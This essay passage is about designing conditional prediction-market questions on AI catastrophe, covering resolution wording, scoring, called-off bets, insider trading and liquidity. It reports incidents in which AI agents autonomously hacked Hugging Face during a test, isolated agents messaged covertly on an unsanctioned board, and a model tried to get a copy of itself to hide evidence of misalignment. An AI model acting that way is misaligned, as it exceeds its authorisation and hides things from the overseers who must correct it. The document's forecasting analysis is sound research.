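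Even the tight version depends heavily on OpenAI's decisions. The company writes the definition, runs many of the tests, chooses when to publish and bears the commercial cost of any restrictions. It could delay an awkward finding, or announce one early out of caution or to advertise a powerful model. Whether the condition is met therefore depends on the company's candor as well as the model's abilities. A forecaster who thinks only a careful developer would make such an announcement might give a lower P(U given C) than the abilities alone would justify. Employees who know the result could also bet before anyone else does.

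An outside evaluator only partly solves this. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR understood the review as a check for confidential material and did not change its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR still judged that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. A condition could therefore accept either the developer's statement or a named evaluator's finding that a model has crossed the developer's threshold, and resolve No if both are silent.

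A source with no stake in the outcome can also cause a question to resolve incorrectly. *What to do when prediction markets fail*, an essay from the venture capital firm a16z crypto, describes a market on when a US government shutdown would end, which relied on a federal agency's website. President Trump signed the funding bill on November 12, but the agency didn't update the site until the next day, and traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost.

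### Dates, missing tests and judges

A test result has several dates: the model's release, the score's publication and any later correction. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* covers models released by August 31 and allows METR two more months to publish its figures. A question also needs a rule for corrections. The blogger akimakimov's *AGI Progress Journal* (2026) recorded METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as 14.5 hours on February 20. METR later revised it to about 12 hours. A condition requiring at least 14 hours would have been met in February but not after the revision, so a market that resolved before then would have paid the wrong side.

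Tests can also become useless before a question closes. Under Manifold's August market, a trader posted an informal poll of METR staff about time horizons at the end of 2026. On average, the 10 to 12 respondents put only about a 60% chance on the question resolving unambiguously. In Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon*, which uses a stricter 80% success rate, one trader said they would now bet on "n/a". An earlier Metaculus question, romeodean's *How many METR tasks will be completed before 2025?* (2024), was annulled, so its eight forecasters got no scores. One remedy is the successor clause in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*. It allows METR to replace its tasks if the new ones are clearly a successor and comparably difficult at the same time horizon.

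If no successor exists, C should usually resolve No instead of void. Suppose that in 100 of the invented pair's thousand futures, METR publishes no usable figure because models have outgrown its tasks, and 10 of those futures end in catastrophe. Voiding C leaves 900 futures with 40 catastrophes, which omits a fifth of the total risk. If C resolves No, the not-C branch keeps all 800 futures and 20 catastrophes. The branch's 2.5% risk is an average of 10% in the futures without a usable figure and about 1.4% in the rest. A separate question on whether METR will publish a usable figure lets readers see how much of the branch is untested.

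Someone must still decide the cases that the question's text doesn't cover. The a16z crypto essay describes a market on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit, which attracted over $200 million in bets. It first resolved Yes, then changed to No after holders of a cryptocurrency token disputed the result. On smaller markets, the judge is often the person who wrote the question. The creator of one Manifold market on sudden jumps in AI ability promised not to bet on it. But the market's background dated from mid-2024, and the creator didn't settle on METR's 50% horizon as the measure until a clarification in September 2025. Anyone who had bet before the clarification then held a bet on a somewhat different question.

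### Trying incident wording on the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing company Apollo Research, said that no human was in the loop, that nobody intended the attack and that it caused real harm. Two of FRI's indicators describe roughly this kind of event, so the attack is a good test of their wording.

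The power-seeking indicator can resolve Yes if a system engages in one of the listed behaviors, such as autonomous hacking, and developers then try to disable or destroy it. The short summary can be read as requiring that disabling the system cost $5 million, but in the full text of FRI's conditional trees report, the figure is clearly the system's development cost.

The attack meets the hacking criterion, and a leading model almost certainly meets the cost criterion. It is less clear whether OpenAI tried to "disable" an "AI system". Its technical report on the incident (August 2026) describes moving to contain the agents. Stopping them counts if the system is the group of agents running that day, but probably not if it is the underlying model, because other copies of the model would still be running. The first reading seems slightly better, because the question's text doesn't require permanent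 shutdown.

Forecasters would learn less from a Yes on that basis than they had expected. The expert who suggested the indicator was thinking of conflicts that force developers to shut a system down. METR's investigation in August found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. Autonomous hacking is enough for a Yes even if the system was not pursuing power. A tighter version would require the developer to withdraw the model itself from all use for at least 30 days and give the listed behavior as the reason.

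FRI's deceptive AI indicator can resolve Yes in any of three ways by 2030:

- An AI system from a top-three lab does something its designers didn't intend, and an official or company inquiry reports that it acted, or "may have acted", deceptively. Passive concealment counts.
- Such a system causes at least $10,000 of damage, in 2022 dollars, through an unintended action, and an expert panel concludes that it hid or misrepresented its plans.
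- A top lab publicly reports that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively.

The attack could meet the inquiry route. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, which a judge might call passive concealment. The damage route can't be met until someone appoints a panel. The lab-report route may have been met before the attack. In its June post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR mentions incidents reported by OpenAI in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. Whether these meet the route depends only on whether OpenAI's disclosure to an evaluator, which published it with OpenAI's approval, counts as a public report by the lab.

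An indicator that resolves this easily provides little information. It is also uncertain which way the forecast should move. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and shared such overt misbehavior, and said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

Incident questions share the reporter problem, because the company involved usually holds the evidence. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by July 24 OpenAI faced growing calls to disclose more. On Metaculus, 14 forecasters gave a 7% chance that someone would confirm before 2027 that the "swarm" of agents took any OpenAI model weights, the files that make up a trained model (*Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm"*). That figure depends on both whether the agents took any weights and whether someone would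 confirm it in time. Resolving a question about the theft itself would require an investigator with access to OpenAI's records.

### Leo Gao's "warning shot" market

The AI researcher Leo Gao set a stricter condition in the Manifold market *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?*. A single event had to make several major AI organizations sharply change direction at the same time and put substantially more effort into alignment. The market's probability was 16% with 67 traders in April 2025 and 18% with 69 traders that December.

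The criteria are contradictory, because one sentence requires "more than 2" organizations and another requires "at least two". The eligible organizations are OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta AI Research, Google, Microsoft and the Chinese institute BAAI. Anthropic is missing. Google and DeepMind are listed separately although Google owns DeepMind, so one company's change of policy might count twice.

In 2026, OpenAI came closest to meeting the test. Axios reported in August that the company had paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. In September, the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI had more broadly paused work with its most capable models, but a different incident triggered that pause, and Gao's text excludes the cumulative effect of several events. It is harder to find a second listed organization that qualifies. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg had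 cited a delay to Meta's Muse model over safety and security concerns, but a delayed release isn't clearly a shift toward alignment. OpenAI's decision to stop training on the live internet, which AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists from an October 23 report, came three days after the deadline and would have involved only one company anyway.

No is therefore the better reading of the criteria, although a trader with a Yes bet could make a case for OpenAI and Meta. An earlier exchange on the page also favors No. When a trader asked whether OpenAI's eight-month wait before releasing GPT-4 counted, the reply was that the wait continued a gradual trend, followed no obvious single event and had not made other labs shift. The reply appears to be Gao's, and according to Manifold's label beside it, whoever wrote it was betting on No. He may well have been right, but the person who resolves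 a question shouldn't have a bet on it.

A more serious problem with using the market as the condition for a catastrophe forecast is that a Yes requires both a frightening event and a constructive response from the labs, which probably push the risk in opposite directions. This would make P(U given C) hard to interpret. It's better to use the event alone as C and ask about the response in a separate question.

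Response questions need careful wording too. Manifold's *[Metaculus] Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause*, which had a deadline at the end of 2025, required a pause on "all training runs above a certain size". OpenAI defined its 2026 pauses by the kind of training and the model's abilities, not by size, so they would probably not have counted under the same wording, even though they were the kind of event the question was about.

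### Choosing what counts as U

Nobody would dispute how bad extinction is, but FRI's cutoff for it, a population below 5,000, excludes a disaster that kills half of humanity. People who bet on extinction also could never collect their winnings.

Survivors could resolve a question about the deaths of 10% of humanity (more than 800 million people today), and it covers many more of the futures people fear. The wording needs to limit the period over which the deaths occur, because a slow rise in mortality over decades is a different kind of event. It also needs a rule on which causes count, for example whether to include deaths from a virus that a terrorist designed with an AI model.

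Loss of control without deaths matters to many researchers but is hard to measure. FRI's administrative disempowerment question sets numerical thresholds, such as AI systems cutting off 1% of a country's population from their money for a year. FRI notes that British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 for reasons linked to possible financial crime. That is a little over one account per hundred residents, so an automated fraud filter that banks fully control might come close to the threshold. Another draft question would ask the public whether one AI system has more control over the world than the richest country's government. A survey can measure what people believe about this, but they could easily be wrong.

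Smaller harms are easier to score within a forecaster's lifetime. One of FRI's questions sets the threshold at 10,000 deaths caused by AI within a year, by 2070. As written, it could include people killed by AI-guided weapons that soldiers used as intended. A threshold in dollars also needs limits, because few people would call it an AI disaster that technology companies lost about $1 trillion in market value when the Chinese developer DeepSeek rose to fame in January 2025.

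A question about a smaller harm can't simply replace one about a larger harm, because a finding that makes 10,000 deaths more likely may barely change the probability of 800 million. For the invented pair, the 10% threshold is a reasonable compromise. A companion question on 10,000 deaths, with the same C, could provide earlier feedback.

### A complete pair

The condition below states the invented finding in full, using the easier reading of FRI's replication question. A 20-hour time horizon would be a poor condition, because a capable model could reach it without doing anything dangerous.

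> Condition C resolves Yes if, after this pair opens and by December 31, 2027 (UTC), METR or the UK AI Security Institute publishes on its own website a test in which one AI system succeeded in at least half of ten or more attempts. An attempt succeeds if the system, without human help after the start, rents servers from at least two providers using money or accounts it obtained during the attempt, starts a working copy of itself on those servers, and keeps at least one copy running for 72 hours while the testers try to shut down every copy. Simulated providers count, as do models with their safeguards removed. The system need not break into private computing clusters. Any attempt that the publisher classes as cheating is a failure. The judges rule on March 1, 2028, using the report as it stands that day. If no qualifying report exists, for whatever reason, C resolves No. Outcome U resolves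 Yes if, within some period of five years or less that starts after this pair opens and ends by December 31, 2050, AI systems cause the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. An AI system causes a death if the death would very probably not have happened without something the system did or produced, whether or not a person intended it. If U happens before a qualifying report appears, C resolves No. Question 1 is whether U will resolve Yes if C resolves Yes, and Question 2 is whether U will resolve Yes if C resolves No. The platform voids the question whose condition fails. Three judges, named before opening, decide disputes by majority and publish their reasons within 30 days. They may not bet on the pair or take money from an AI developer. The platform replaces departing judges under the same rules. Judges may clarify the text but may not change a threshold.

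The question pair still uses the same invented probabilities. The platform should also ask whether METR or the institute will publish any such test by the deadline, whatever the result.

Before opening a pair, the writer can invent ten awkward results and have two people resolve each one separately. Any disagreement points to a gap in the text. These faults are worth looking for:

- Two published figures fit the wording but fall on opposite sides of the threshold.
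- A current model has already met the condition, or the threshold is beyond what the test can measure.
- The title or summary describes a different event from the full criteria.
- A list joined by "or" includes one route to Yes that is much easier than the others.
- Yes depends on a confirmation that nobody has to give, or that an interested company can block.
- The text doesn't specify whether the date of the event, the report or the correction counts.
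- A missing test voids the pair in the futures where the risk is highest.
- The condition combines a danger with people's response to it.
- The judge has a bet on the answer or works for a company it concerns.

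## Choosing how forecasters are scored or paid

The platform will void one question in the pair, so forecasters need a reason to forecast both carefully before they know which one will count. A platform can score their forecasts, take bets and refund them if the condition fails, or sell contracts on combinations of C and U. If forecasters believe the invented numbers, each method should produce the same forecasts of 15% and 2.5%. The methods differ in how much money they tie up, how many markets they need and how easily someone who knows or controls the test result can exploit them.

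### Scoring a conditional pair on Metaculus

Once C and U exist as separate questions on Metaculus, a user can link them as a pair. A forecaster then enters 15% under "if Yes" and 2.5% under "if No". If the judges rule on March 1, 2028, that C did not happen, Metaculus stops taking forecasts on the "if Yes" question, and only the 2.5% forecast can be scored.

The site's Baseline score is the logarithmic rule on a different scale, where a forecast of 50% scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100. If x is the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome:

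Baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ x)

| Branch | Forecast | Score if U happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score if the branch survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 15% | −174 | +77 | +39 |
| not-C | 2.5% | −432 | +96 | +83 |

A forecaster who believes 15% on the C branch expects 39 points there for entering 15%, 29 for entering 5%, and 30 for entering 30%. P(C) doesn't change which entry is best, because it only determines how likely the branch is to be scored. Honest reporting is therefore the best strategy on both branches, as long as the forecaster can't influence C.

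Forecasters have less reason to work hard on a conditional forecast that probably won't be scored. If correcting a careless forecast from 5% to 15% earns 10 points when condition C happens, and C has a 20% chance, the expected gain is only 2 points.

The timing of scores matters more. Metaculus normally averages a forecaster's score over the whole life of a question. If the pair opened on January 1, 2027, and took forecasts until the end of 2050, only about 5% of that time would come before the ruling on C. Forecasters could revise their numbers afterwards, so nearly all of the score would come from ordinary forecasts of U, made when forecasters already knew whether the finding had appeared. The pair should stop taking forecasts once C is known, or use a "spot score", which counts only the forecast standing at a chosen time.

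Cash prizes can also distort forecasts. Metaculus divides a tournament's prize pool in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total Peer score, which compares their forecasts with those of everyone else who answered the same questions. Someone with a total of 40 gets four times as much as someone with 20, while anyone below zero gets nothing. With only a few questions, forecasters can raise their expected prize by gambling on an extreme forecast. Metaculus considers the method essentially proper only for tournaments with enough independent questions, so a conditional pair should be one of many questions instead of having its own prize pool.

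### Bets that are called off if C fails

In a called-off bet, traders get their money back if the condition does not occur. A contract on U given C costs 15 cents in the invented example. It pays $1 if C and U both happen and nothing if C happens without U. The thousand futures show why 15 cents is fair:

- In 800 futures C fails, and the buyer gets the 15 cents back.
- In 170 futures C happens without U, and the buyer loses 15 cents.
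- In 30 futures both happen, and the buyer gains 85 cents.

The losses and gains each total $25.50. Refunded contracts produce no gain or loss, so the fair price would still be 15 cents if C were much more likely, provided the risk given C stayed the same. A trader who thinks that risk is really 25% expects to gain 10 cents per contract if C happens, or an average of 2 cents when refunded contracts are included.

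For each contract, the buyer puts up 15 cents and the seller puts up 85. There is an 80% chance that both get their money back in March 2028. Otherwise, it may stay locked until 2050, usually without interest. The not-C branch needs its own market, where a contract costs 2.5 cents and the money is much more likely to stay locked until 2050. Estimating P(C) requires a third market.

Because bets on one branch are always refunded, the same dollar can in principle back bets on both. An exchange could split each dollar into two vouchers, one worth $1 if C happens and the other worth $1 if it doesn't. Traders would bet on U given C using only C vouchers. If C didn't happen, those bets would become worthless, but their not-C vouchers would pay back the original dollar.

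Seer's *Conditional Markets* describes how conditional markets work on a prediction market that uses cryptocurrency. Traders stake tokens from a "parent" market in a "child" market, and any winnings come back as parent tokens. If the parent market resolves against those tokens, the child market becomes obsolete, and traders get the equivalent of a refund only if they also hold the opposite parent token. Someone who buys only the parent token for condition C, at 20 cents, is therefore also betting that C will happen.

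### Contracts on C and U together

Joint contracts pay out on a combination of events and need no refunds. For the invented pair, their prices are:

| | U happens | U doesn't happen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C happens | 3 cents | 17 cents | 20 cents |
| C doesn't happen | 2 cents | 78 cents | 80 cents |

Dividing P(C and U) by P(C) gives the probability of U given C, which is 3/20, or 15%. Dividing P(not-C and U) by P(not-C) gives the probability of U given not-C, which is 2/80, or 2.5%. A single market with four answers provides both of these, along with P(C) and P(U). Three separate yes-or-no markets, on C, U and both together, provide the same information, but their prices may be inconsistent if few people trade them.

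The two designs are equivalent in theory, because a trader can build a called-off bet out of these contracts. They buy one "C and U" contract for 3 cents and 15% of a "not-C" contract for 12 cents, spending 15 cents in total. If C doesn't happen, the "not-C" holding pays back the 15 cents. If C happens, they win or lose depending on U.

In practice, small errors matter much more with joint contracts. A one-cent error in the price of "C and U" puts the risk given C at 10% or 20%, while the same error in the price of a called-off bet puts it at 14% or 16%. Traders also have little reason to correct the joint price. Someone who thinks the risk given C is 10% would have to stake 97 cents against "C and U" for an expected gain of 1 cent. The called-off bet isn't much better, since the same trader would stake 85 cents for the same expected gain.

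*Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets*, a post on Manifold, proposes replacing called-off bets with a joint market and says this is likely a strict improvement. The post is about markets where the condition is a decision somebody has to make. When both options are plausible and the outcomes aren't rare, the joint prices are large enough to divide safely. The case is weaker for AI catastrophe because the most important price is only 3 cents.

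### How Manifold and real-money exchanges handle conditions

On Manifold, a called-off bet is usually an ordinary yes-or-no market with a title such as "If C happens, will U happen?" The creator promises to resolve it N/A if C doesn't happen. An N/A resolution reverses the trades, so a user who bought at 10% and sold at 15% loses the profit, and can't be sure of keeping that profit until C resolves.

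If the two branches are separate answers in one market, the creator waits until after the deadline, then resolves the answer whose condition was not met as N/A and leaves the other open. A forecaster who bets on both answers has to put up money for both, even though one bet is certain to be reversed. For a joint market, the creator lists the four combinations of C and U as answers, and their probabilities add up to 100%.

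The refund rule has to be in the question's text. If the creator will resolve the "if C" market No instead of N/A when C doesn't happen, its fair price drops from 15% to 3%, because traders are then betting on "C and U". When traders aren't sure which rule applies, the price could be anywhere in between, and nobody can tell how to interpret it.

Manifold users have suggested "N/A shares", which would pay out if a market resolves N/A, so the site would not have to reverse trades. In the invented pair, such a share would be worth 80 cents in the "if C" market. Anyone buying a position would keep some N/A shares by default, much like the 12 cents of "not-C" in the homemade called-off bet. In September 2025, traders gave Manifold a 5% chance of trying the idea by the end of the year.

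The large real-money exchanges deal mainly in plain contracts on single events. Polymarket runs on software called the Conditional Token Framework, but its shares are "conditional" only in the sense that their value depends on the answer to the question, as with any bet. *Polymarket and the Global Prediction Market Ecosystem* explains that a trader who deposits $1 gets one Yes share and one No share.

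Adding a refund to such a system isn't simple. In the framework, described in Gnosis' *Developer Guide*, the payouts on a question's possible answers must add up to one, and every Yes share gets the same payout, whatever its owner paid for it. If an exchange listed U given C as a plain contract and paid 50 cents on every share if C failed, an 80% chance of C failing would make the contract worth 43 cents instead of 15, and readers could learn very little about U from its price. An exchange that wants conditional bets therefore has to use nested tokens like Seer's or list "C" and "C and U" as two plain contracts and leave readers to divide the prices.

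### When a forecaster knows or controls the test result

Called-off bets are better protected against leaks than joint contracts. Suppose an employee of METR learns in November 2027 that a model has passed the replication test and that METR will publish the result in December. The employee can buy "C" at 20 cents and collect $1, or buy "C and U" at 3 cents and sell it for about 15 cents after publication. The employee can't profit this way from a called-off bet on U given C, because its price is already conditional on C. To profit from that bet, the employee would have to know something more, such as that the finding is worse than traders would expect.

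No design protects against someone who can decide whether C happens. Suppose C requires a model to succeed in at least five of ten replication attempts, and the model clearly succeeds in four but may have cheated in another. If the person classifying that attempt holds 10,000 contracts on C, bought for $2,000, calling it a success makes the contracts worth $10,000.

Manipulation also changes what the condition means. Suppose a corrupt tester makes C happen in 50 of the 800 futures where it otherwise would not have, and those 50 carry the usual 2.5% risk. The risk given C then falls from 15% to 12.5%, even though an honest test would be just as informative. Forecasters who suspect this will lower their forecasts, and readers may wrongly conclude that they consider the dangerous ability less important.

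A forecaster who can prevent C can lie about the probability of U given C without penalty. An evaluator who wants to alarm governments could buy U given C until the price reaches 40 cents, then withhold the finding until after the deadline and get a full refund. On Metaculus, the evaluator could enter 90% under "if Yes" and never receive a score for it. Even a tester who forecasts honestly has a slight reason not to publish, since the expected Baseline score is 83 if C does not happen and 39 if it does.

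### Rules and cases up to 2026

OpenAI fired an employee who had used confidential company information in prediction markets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes a report from Wired. OpenAI did not reveal the bets. Other people may have done the same. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) describes an analysis by the data firm Unusual Whales, which flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts around OpenAI events. In one cluster, 13 new accounts bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI unveiled its web browser. The timing doesn't prove that the traders were insiders.

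None of the known cases of insider betting involves an AI evaluation result, but some are close parallels. In May 2026, American prosecutors charged a Google engineer who had allegedly used internal data to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket bets about search trends (Grantham-Philips, 2026). One bet was that the singer D4vd would be the most-searched person of 2025, which most traders then thought almost impossible, according to the charges described in OPB's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026). An unpublished test score is similar because only a few employees know it until the company posts it. Outside evaluators are most comparable to auditors, and an employee of the accounting firm KPMG reportedly faces charges over Polymarket bets on the firm's audit clients (Tupikova, 2026).

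American law may not stop AI companies from betting on their own confidential test results. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates exchanges such as Kalshi. Its anti-fraud rule generally prohibits trading on non-public information only if the trader obtained or used it deceptively, in breach of a duty to its source, according to The Legal 500's *Prediction Markets And Market Misconduct* (2026). An OpenAI employee who bet on a confidential test result would probably break that rule, but OpenAI itself might not, because the result belongs to the company.

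The CFTC faced a similar difficulty with George Santos, a former congressman who bet on whether he would attend the 2026 State of the Union address. Mondaq's *CFTC Targets George Santos For Manipulative Trading In State Of The Union* explains that the insider trading rules didn't apply, because he was trading on his own information. The CFTC instead treated the case as manipulation, since he had tried to move the price by posting misleading hints about his travel plans. He settled in July 2026, giving up about $17,500 in profits, paying an equal penalty and accepting a three-year trading ban. A developer that dropped hints about a coming evaluation while holding contracts on it might face the same charge.

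The exchanges' own rules are stricter. Kalshi bars trading by anyone with access to non-public information about a contract, anyone with influence over the outcome, and all employees and affiliates of a "source agency". Seward & Kissel's *When Content Becomes Confidential* defines a source agency as essentially the source of the information that decides whether a contract pays. If Kalshi listed C, this would presumably rule out the staff of METR and the UK AI Security Institute, and the ban on influence would cover many people at the developer. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket, Kalshi Take On Insider Trading as Scrutiny Grows* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Polymarket also banned users from betting on events they can influence.

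Enforcement is harder to judge. Kalshi fined a political candidate $2,246.36 and suspended him for five years for betting on his own race, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *CFTC Issues Prediction Markets Enforcement Advisory* (2026). Kalshi now also asks traders about their employment before they can bet on markets it considers risky, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Adds Employment Checks, New Safeguards To Fight Prediction Market Insider Trading*. Employers have been slower to act. Reporters for Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) contacted more than 100 companies and found that only a few, including OpenAI, had explicit rules.

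If insiders are allowed to trade, some of them will be able to change the test result they are betting on. That risk seems worse than learning the result a few weeks later. Insiders also profit at the expense of other traders, who may stop taking part. Some people would still let insiders trade because their bets move the price toward the truth before the official announcement, which could give a valuable early warning of a dangerous AI capability.

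The complete pair bars its judges from betting but doesn't mention the testers or developers. It needs one more rule:

> Nobody may forecast or trade on this pair, or on C, if they work for METR, the UK AI Security Institute, or a developer whose model either organization is testing. The same rule applies to anyone who has seen an unpublished result of such a test.

This rule excludes some of the best-informed people, though they could still publish their estimates without being scored. On Metaculus or Manifold, it would depend largely on users' honesty, since many of them use pseudonyms.

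Scored forecasts are the most practical choice for a pair that runs to 2050 because they don't lock up anyone's money. A joint market makes more sense when C and U are both reasonably likely and readers also want to see P(C).

| Design | Who can use it | What resolves | Money and markets | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored pair | Any registered Metaculus user | The branch that comes true, while Metaculus annuls the other | No stakes. C, U and the linked pair | Most of the score may come from forecasts made after C is known |
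| Called-off bets | Manifold users with play money, or traders on an exchange with nested tokens, such as Seer | The branch that comes true, while traders on the other get refunds | Buyer and seller lock up $1 per contract between them. One market per branch, plus one for P(C) | Someone who can prevent C can distort the price and get a full refund |
| Joint contracts | Manifold users, or traders on any exchange willing to list the combinations | Every contract, with no refunds | $1 for a full set of answers. One market with four answers, or three yes-or-no markets | A one-cent error in a small price greatly changes the result, and insiders can profit from knowing C |

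## Getting enough trading on questions that take decades to resolve

Under any design, a price means little if hardly anyone trades at it. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events, before 2100*, the site's copy of the FRI series, had two traders in May 2026. It also showed two figures in mana (Ṁ), Ṁ4k and Ṁ230. Judging by busier markets, the first is liquidity, a measure of how much people can trade without moving the price far, and the second is the total traded so far. Manifold gives each new user Ṁ1,000, more than four times that total.

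Other markets on AI catastrophes have the same problem. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* describes a Manifold series about the size of an AI disaster before 2029, in which all but one of the questions had fewer than 15 traders. But a distant deadline doesn't always put people off. Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome, what will be the reason?* closes in 2200 and has 593 traders and about Ṁ370,000 of trading. Its answers are rival theories of how AGI might turn out well, and people probably enjoy arguing about those more than working out conditional probabilities.

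### Testing the prices against each other

P(U) must lie between the two branches of a pair, and all the pairs in the FRI series share the same U, so one value of P(U) should fit them all. The table applies this test to Manifold's prices from May 2026. To work out the P(U) each pair implies, it also uses spring 2025 prices for the conditions, taken from Manifold's separate markets on the shutdown and administrative disempowerment and from its *Between 2023 and 2030, will revenue from deep learning double every two years?*

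| Condition | P(U) if it happens | P(U) if it doesn't | P(C) | Traders on C | Implied P(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking AI shut down by 2050 | 45% | 13% | 66% | 8 | 34% |
| Administrative disempowerment by 2030 | 34% | 8% | 34% | 5 | 17% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years | 13% | 5% | 25% | 3 | 7% |

The three implied values for the same event range from 7% to 34%. The year between the two sets of prices doesn't explain this, because no values of P(C) would make the pairs agree comfortably. The shutdown pair requires P(U) to be at least 13%, while the revenue pair requires it to be at most 13%. Both can be right only if the shutdown is impossible and the revenue is certain to double, give or take some rounding. Manifold's traders believed neither, and the Hugging Face attack may already have met the shutdown condition. (The table omits the fourth pair, whose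 branches both assume a catastrophe.)

Each price is probably a quick guess about one answer, and nobody has gone back to make the guesses consistent. The two traders are unlikely to have a strange theory in which all these numbers make sense. In a busy market, people look for contradictions like this because they can profit from them.

The profit here is poor. Suppose each contract pays 100 mana. A trader buys Yes on both branches of the revenue pair, for 13 and 5 mana, and No on both branches of the shutdown pair, for 55 and 87. Manifold later refunds one branch of each pair. The trader is left with one Yes and one No on the same event, which together pay 100 mana. In the best case, in which developers shut down a power-seeking system and revenue doesn't double, these two contracts cost 60 mana. In the worst case they cost 100, and the trader breaks even.

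But the payout comes in 2100, so the trade isn't worth making, even though it can't lose as long as someone is alive to collect. Turning 60 mana into 100 over 74 years is a return of about 0.7% a year, and another 100 mana would be tied up until the refunds arrived. The trader could also do this only on a small scale, since each purchase pushes the prices toward consistency.

Small errors like these matter most when the probabilities are small. A one-cent error can turn the invented pair's 15% into 20%, and it would have a larger effect at the Metaculus medians for extinction and administrative disempowerment, which are 2% and 7.9%. At those values, raising the joint price from 1 cent to 2 cents, the smallest change visible on a site that displays whole percentages, would double the implied risk of extinction given disempowerment from about 13% to about 25%.

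Forecasts from small groups can be just as unstable even without trading. On Metaculus' *Between 2023 and 2030, will revenue from deep learning double every two years?* (2024), 29 forecasters gave a 40% chance in August 2025, after the forecast had moved 21 percentage points in a week.

### Paying a machine to trade with everyone

In an ordinary market, a buyer needs a seller, and an obscure question may not attract both. The economist Robin Hanson calls this the thin market problem in *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (2013). His solution is an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell at a stated price and adjusts the price after every trade. A sponsor covers its losses.

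The version in Hanson (2007), *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, sets the price of a Yes contract from the number of Yes contracts it has sold, y, and the number of No contracts it has sold, n:

price of Yes = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

The price is 50 cents when equal numbers of Yes and No contracts have been sold. To open at 10 cents, the sponsor starts the count with more No contracts than Yes. The sponsor also chooses b, which determines how much trading it takes to move the price. With b = $1,000, a trader must buy about 463 Yes contracts, for a total of $57, to move the price from 10 to 15 cents. With b = $100, it would take a tenth as many.

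The formula is the logarithmic scoring rule in another form. A trader who moves the probability of the actual outcome from an old value to a new one earns b × ln(new/old), which is exactly the improvement in the log score. If only one person trades, the sponsor is in effect paying a forecaster by a proper scoring rule. The same formula also runs a market when hundreds of people trade, and Hanson (2003) presents this flexibility as the main attraction in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*.

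If the market opens at 50%, the sponsor can lose at most b ln 2, or $693 when b is $1,000. But opening at 50% wastes money when the catastrophe is unlikely. The first person to move the price to 15% would expect to make about $270 if 15% is the right probability, mostly for pointing out that the catastrophe is less likely than not. A sponsor who opens at 10% could lose up to $2,303 if U happens and $105 if it doesn't. If 10% is the true chance and traders eventually learn whether U happens, the sponsor's expected loss is $325.

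Now suppose the price of U given C is 10 cents and a trader correctly believes that it should be 15. Moving the price to 15 cents has two possible results if C happens:

- With U, the trader makes 1,000 × ln(0.15/0.10) = $405.
- Without U, the trader loses 1,000 × ln(0.90/0.85) = $57.

The expected profit is 0.15 × 405 − 0.85 × 57, or about $12. But there is an 80% chance that C fails and the trader gets the money back, which reduces the expected profit to about $2.45, too little to pay for ten minutes of careful thought. To raise the expected profit to $100, the sponsor would need a b of about $41,000, and could then lose $94,000 if U happened in a market that opened at 10%.

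The logarithmic rule has an advantage for conditional pairs. Hanson proves that under this rule a bet on U given C leaves the price of C unchanged, and that no other scoring rule of this kind has that property when there are at least three possible outcomes. Someone who knows a lot about catastrophes but nothing about METR's test schedule can therefore correct the probability of U given C without changing the price of C.

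Combinations also cost the sponsor nothing extra. If the sponsor opens separate markets on C and U at the invented probabilities of 20% and 5%, with b at $1,000 in each, the expected cost is up to $699. One market on all four combinations of C and U has an expected cost of up to $679. The sponsor saves $20 because it doesn't have to pay traders for information about U that they already have from C. This saving is the 0.0295 bits of VOI calculated earlier, converted to natural logarithms and multiplied by b.

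A market maker doesn't attract traders by itself. Hanson's slides describe two markets funded by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. DAGGRE covered foreign events from 2011 to 2013, with about 100 claims open at a time and about 300 users a month. It paid users $3,000 a month, but not according to how well they forecast. Its successor, SciCast, was to cover science and technology with about 1,000 claims and 3,000 unpaid users. Both markets work out to only about three users per claim, so even well-funded projects with several thousand users would have struggled to attract many traders to every question.

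### What it costs to wait until 2050

A sponsor can fix a shortage of sellers, but traders also have to leave their money in the market for decades. Suppose they could earn 4% a year elsewhere and the exchange pays no interest. A dollar invested elsewhere for 24 years would grow to $2.56, so a contract that pays $1 in 2050 is worth only 39 cents today, even if it's certain to pay out.

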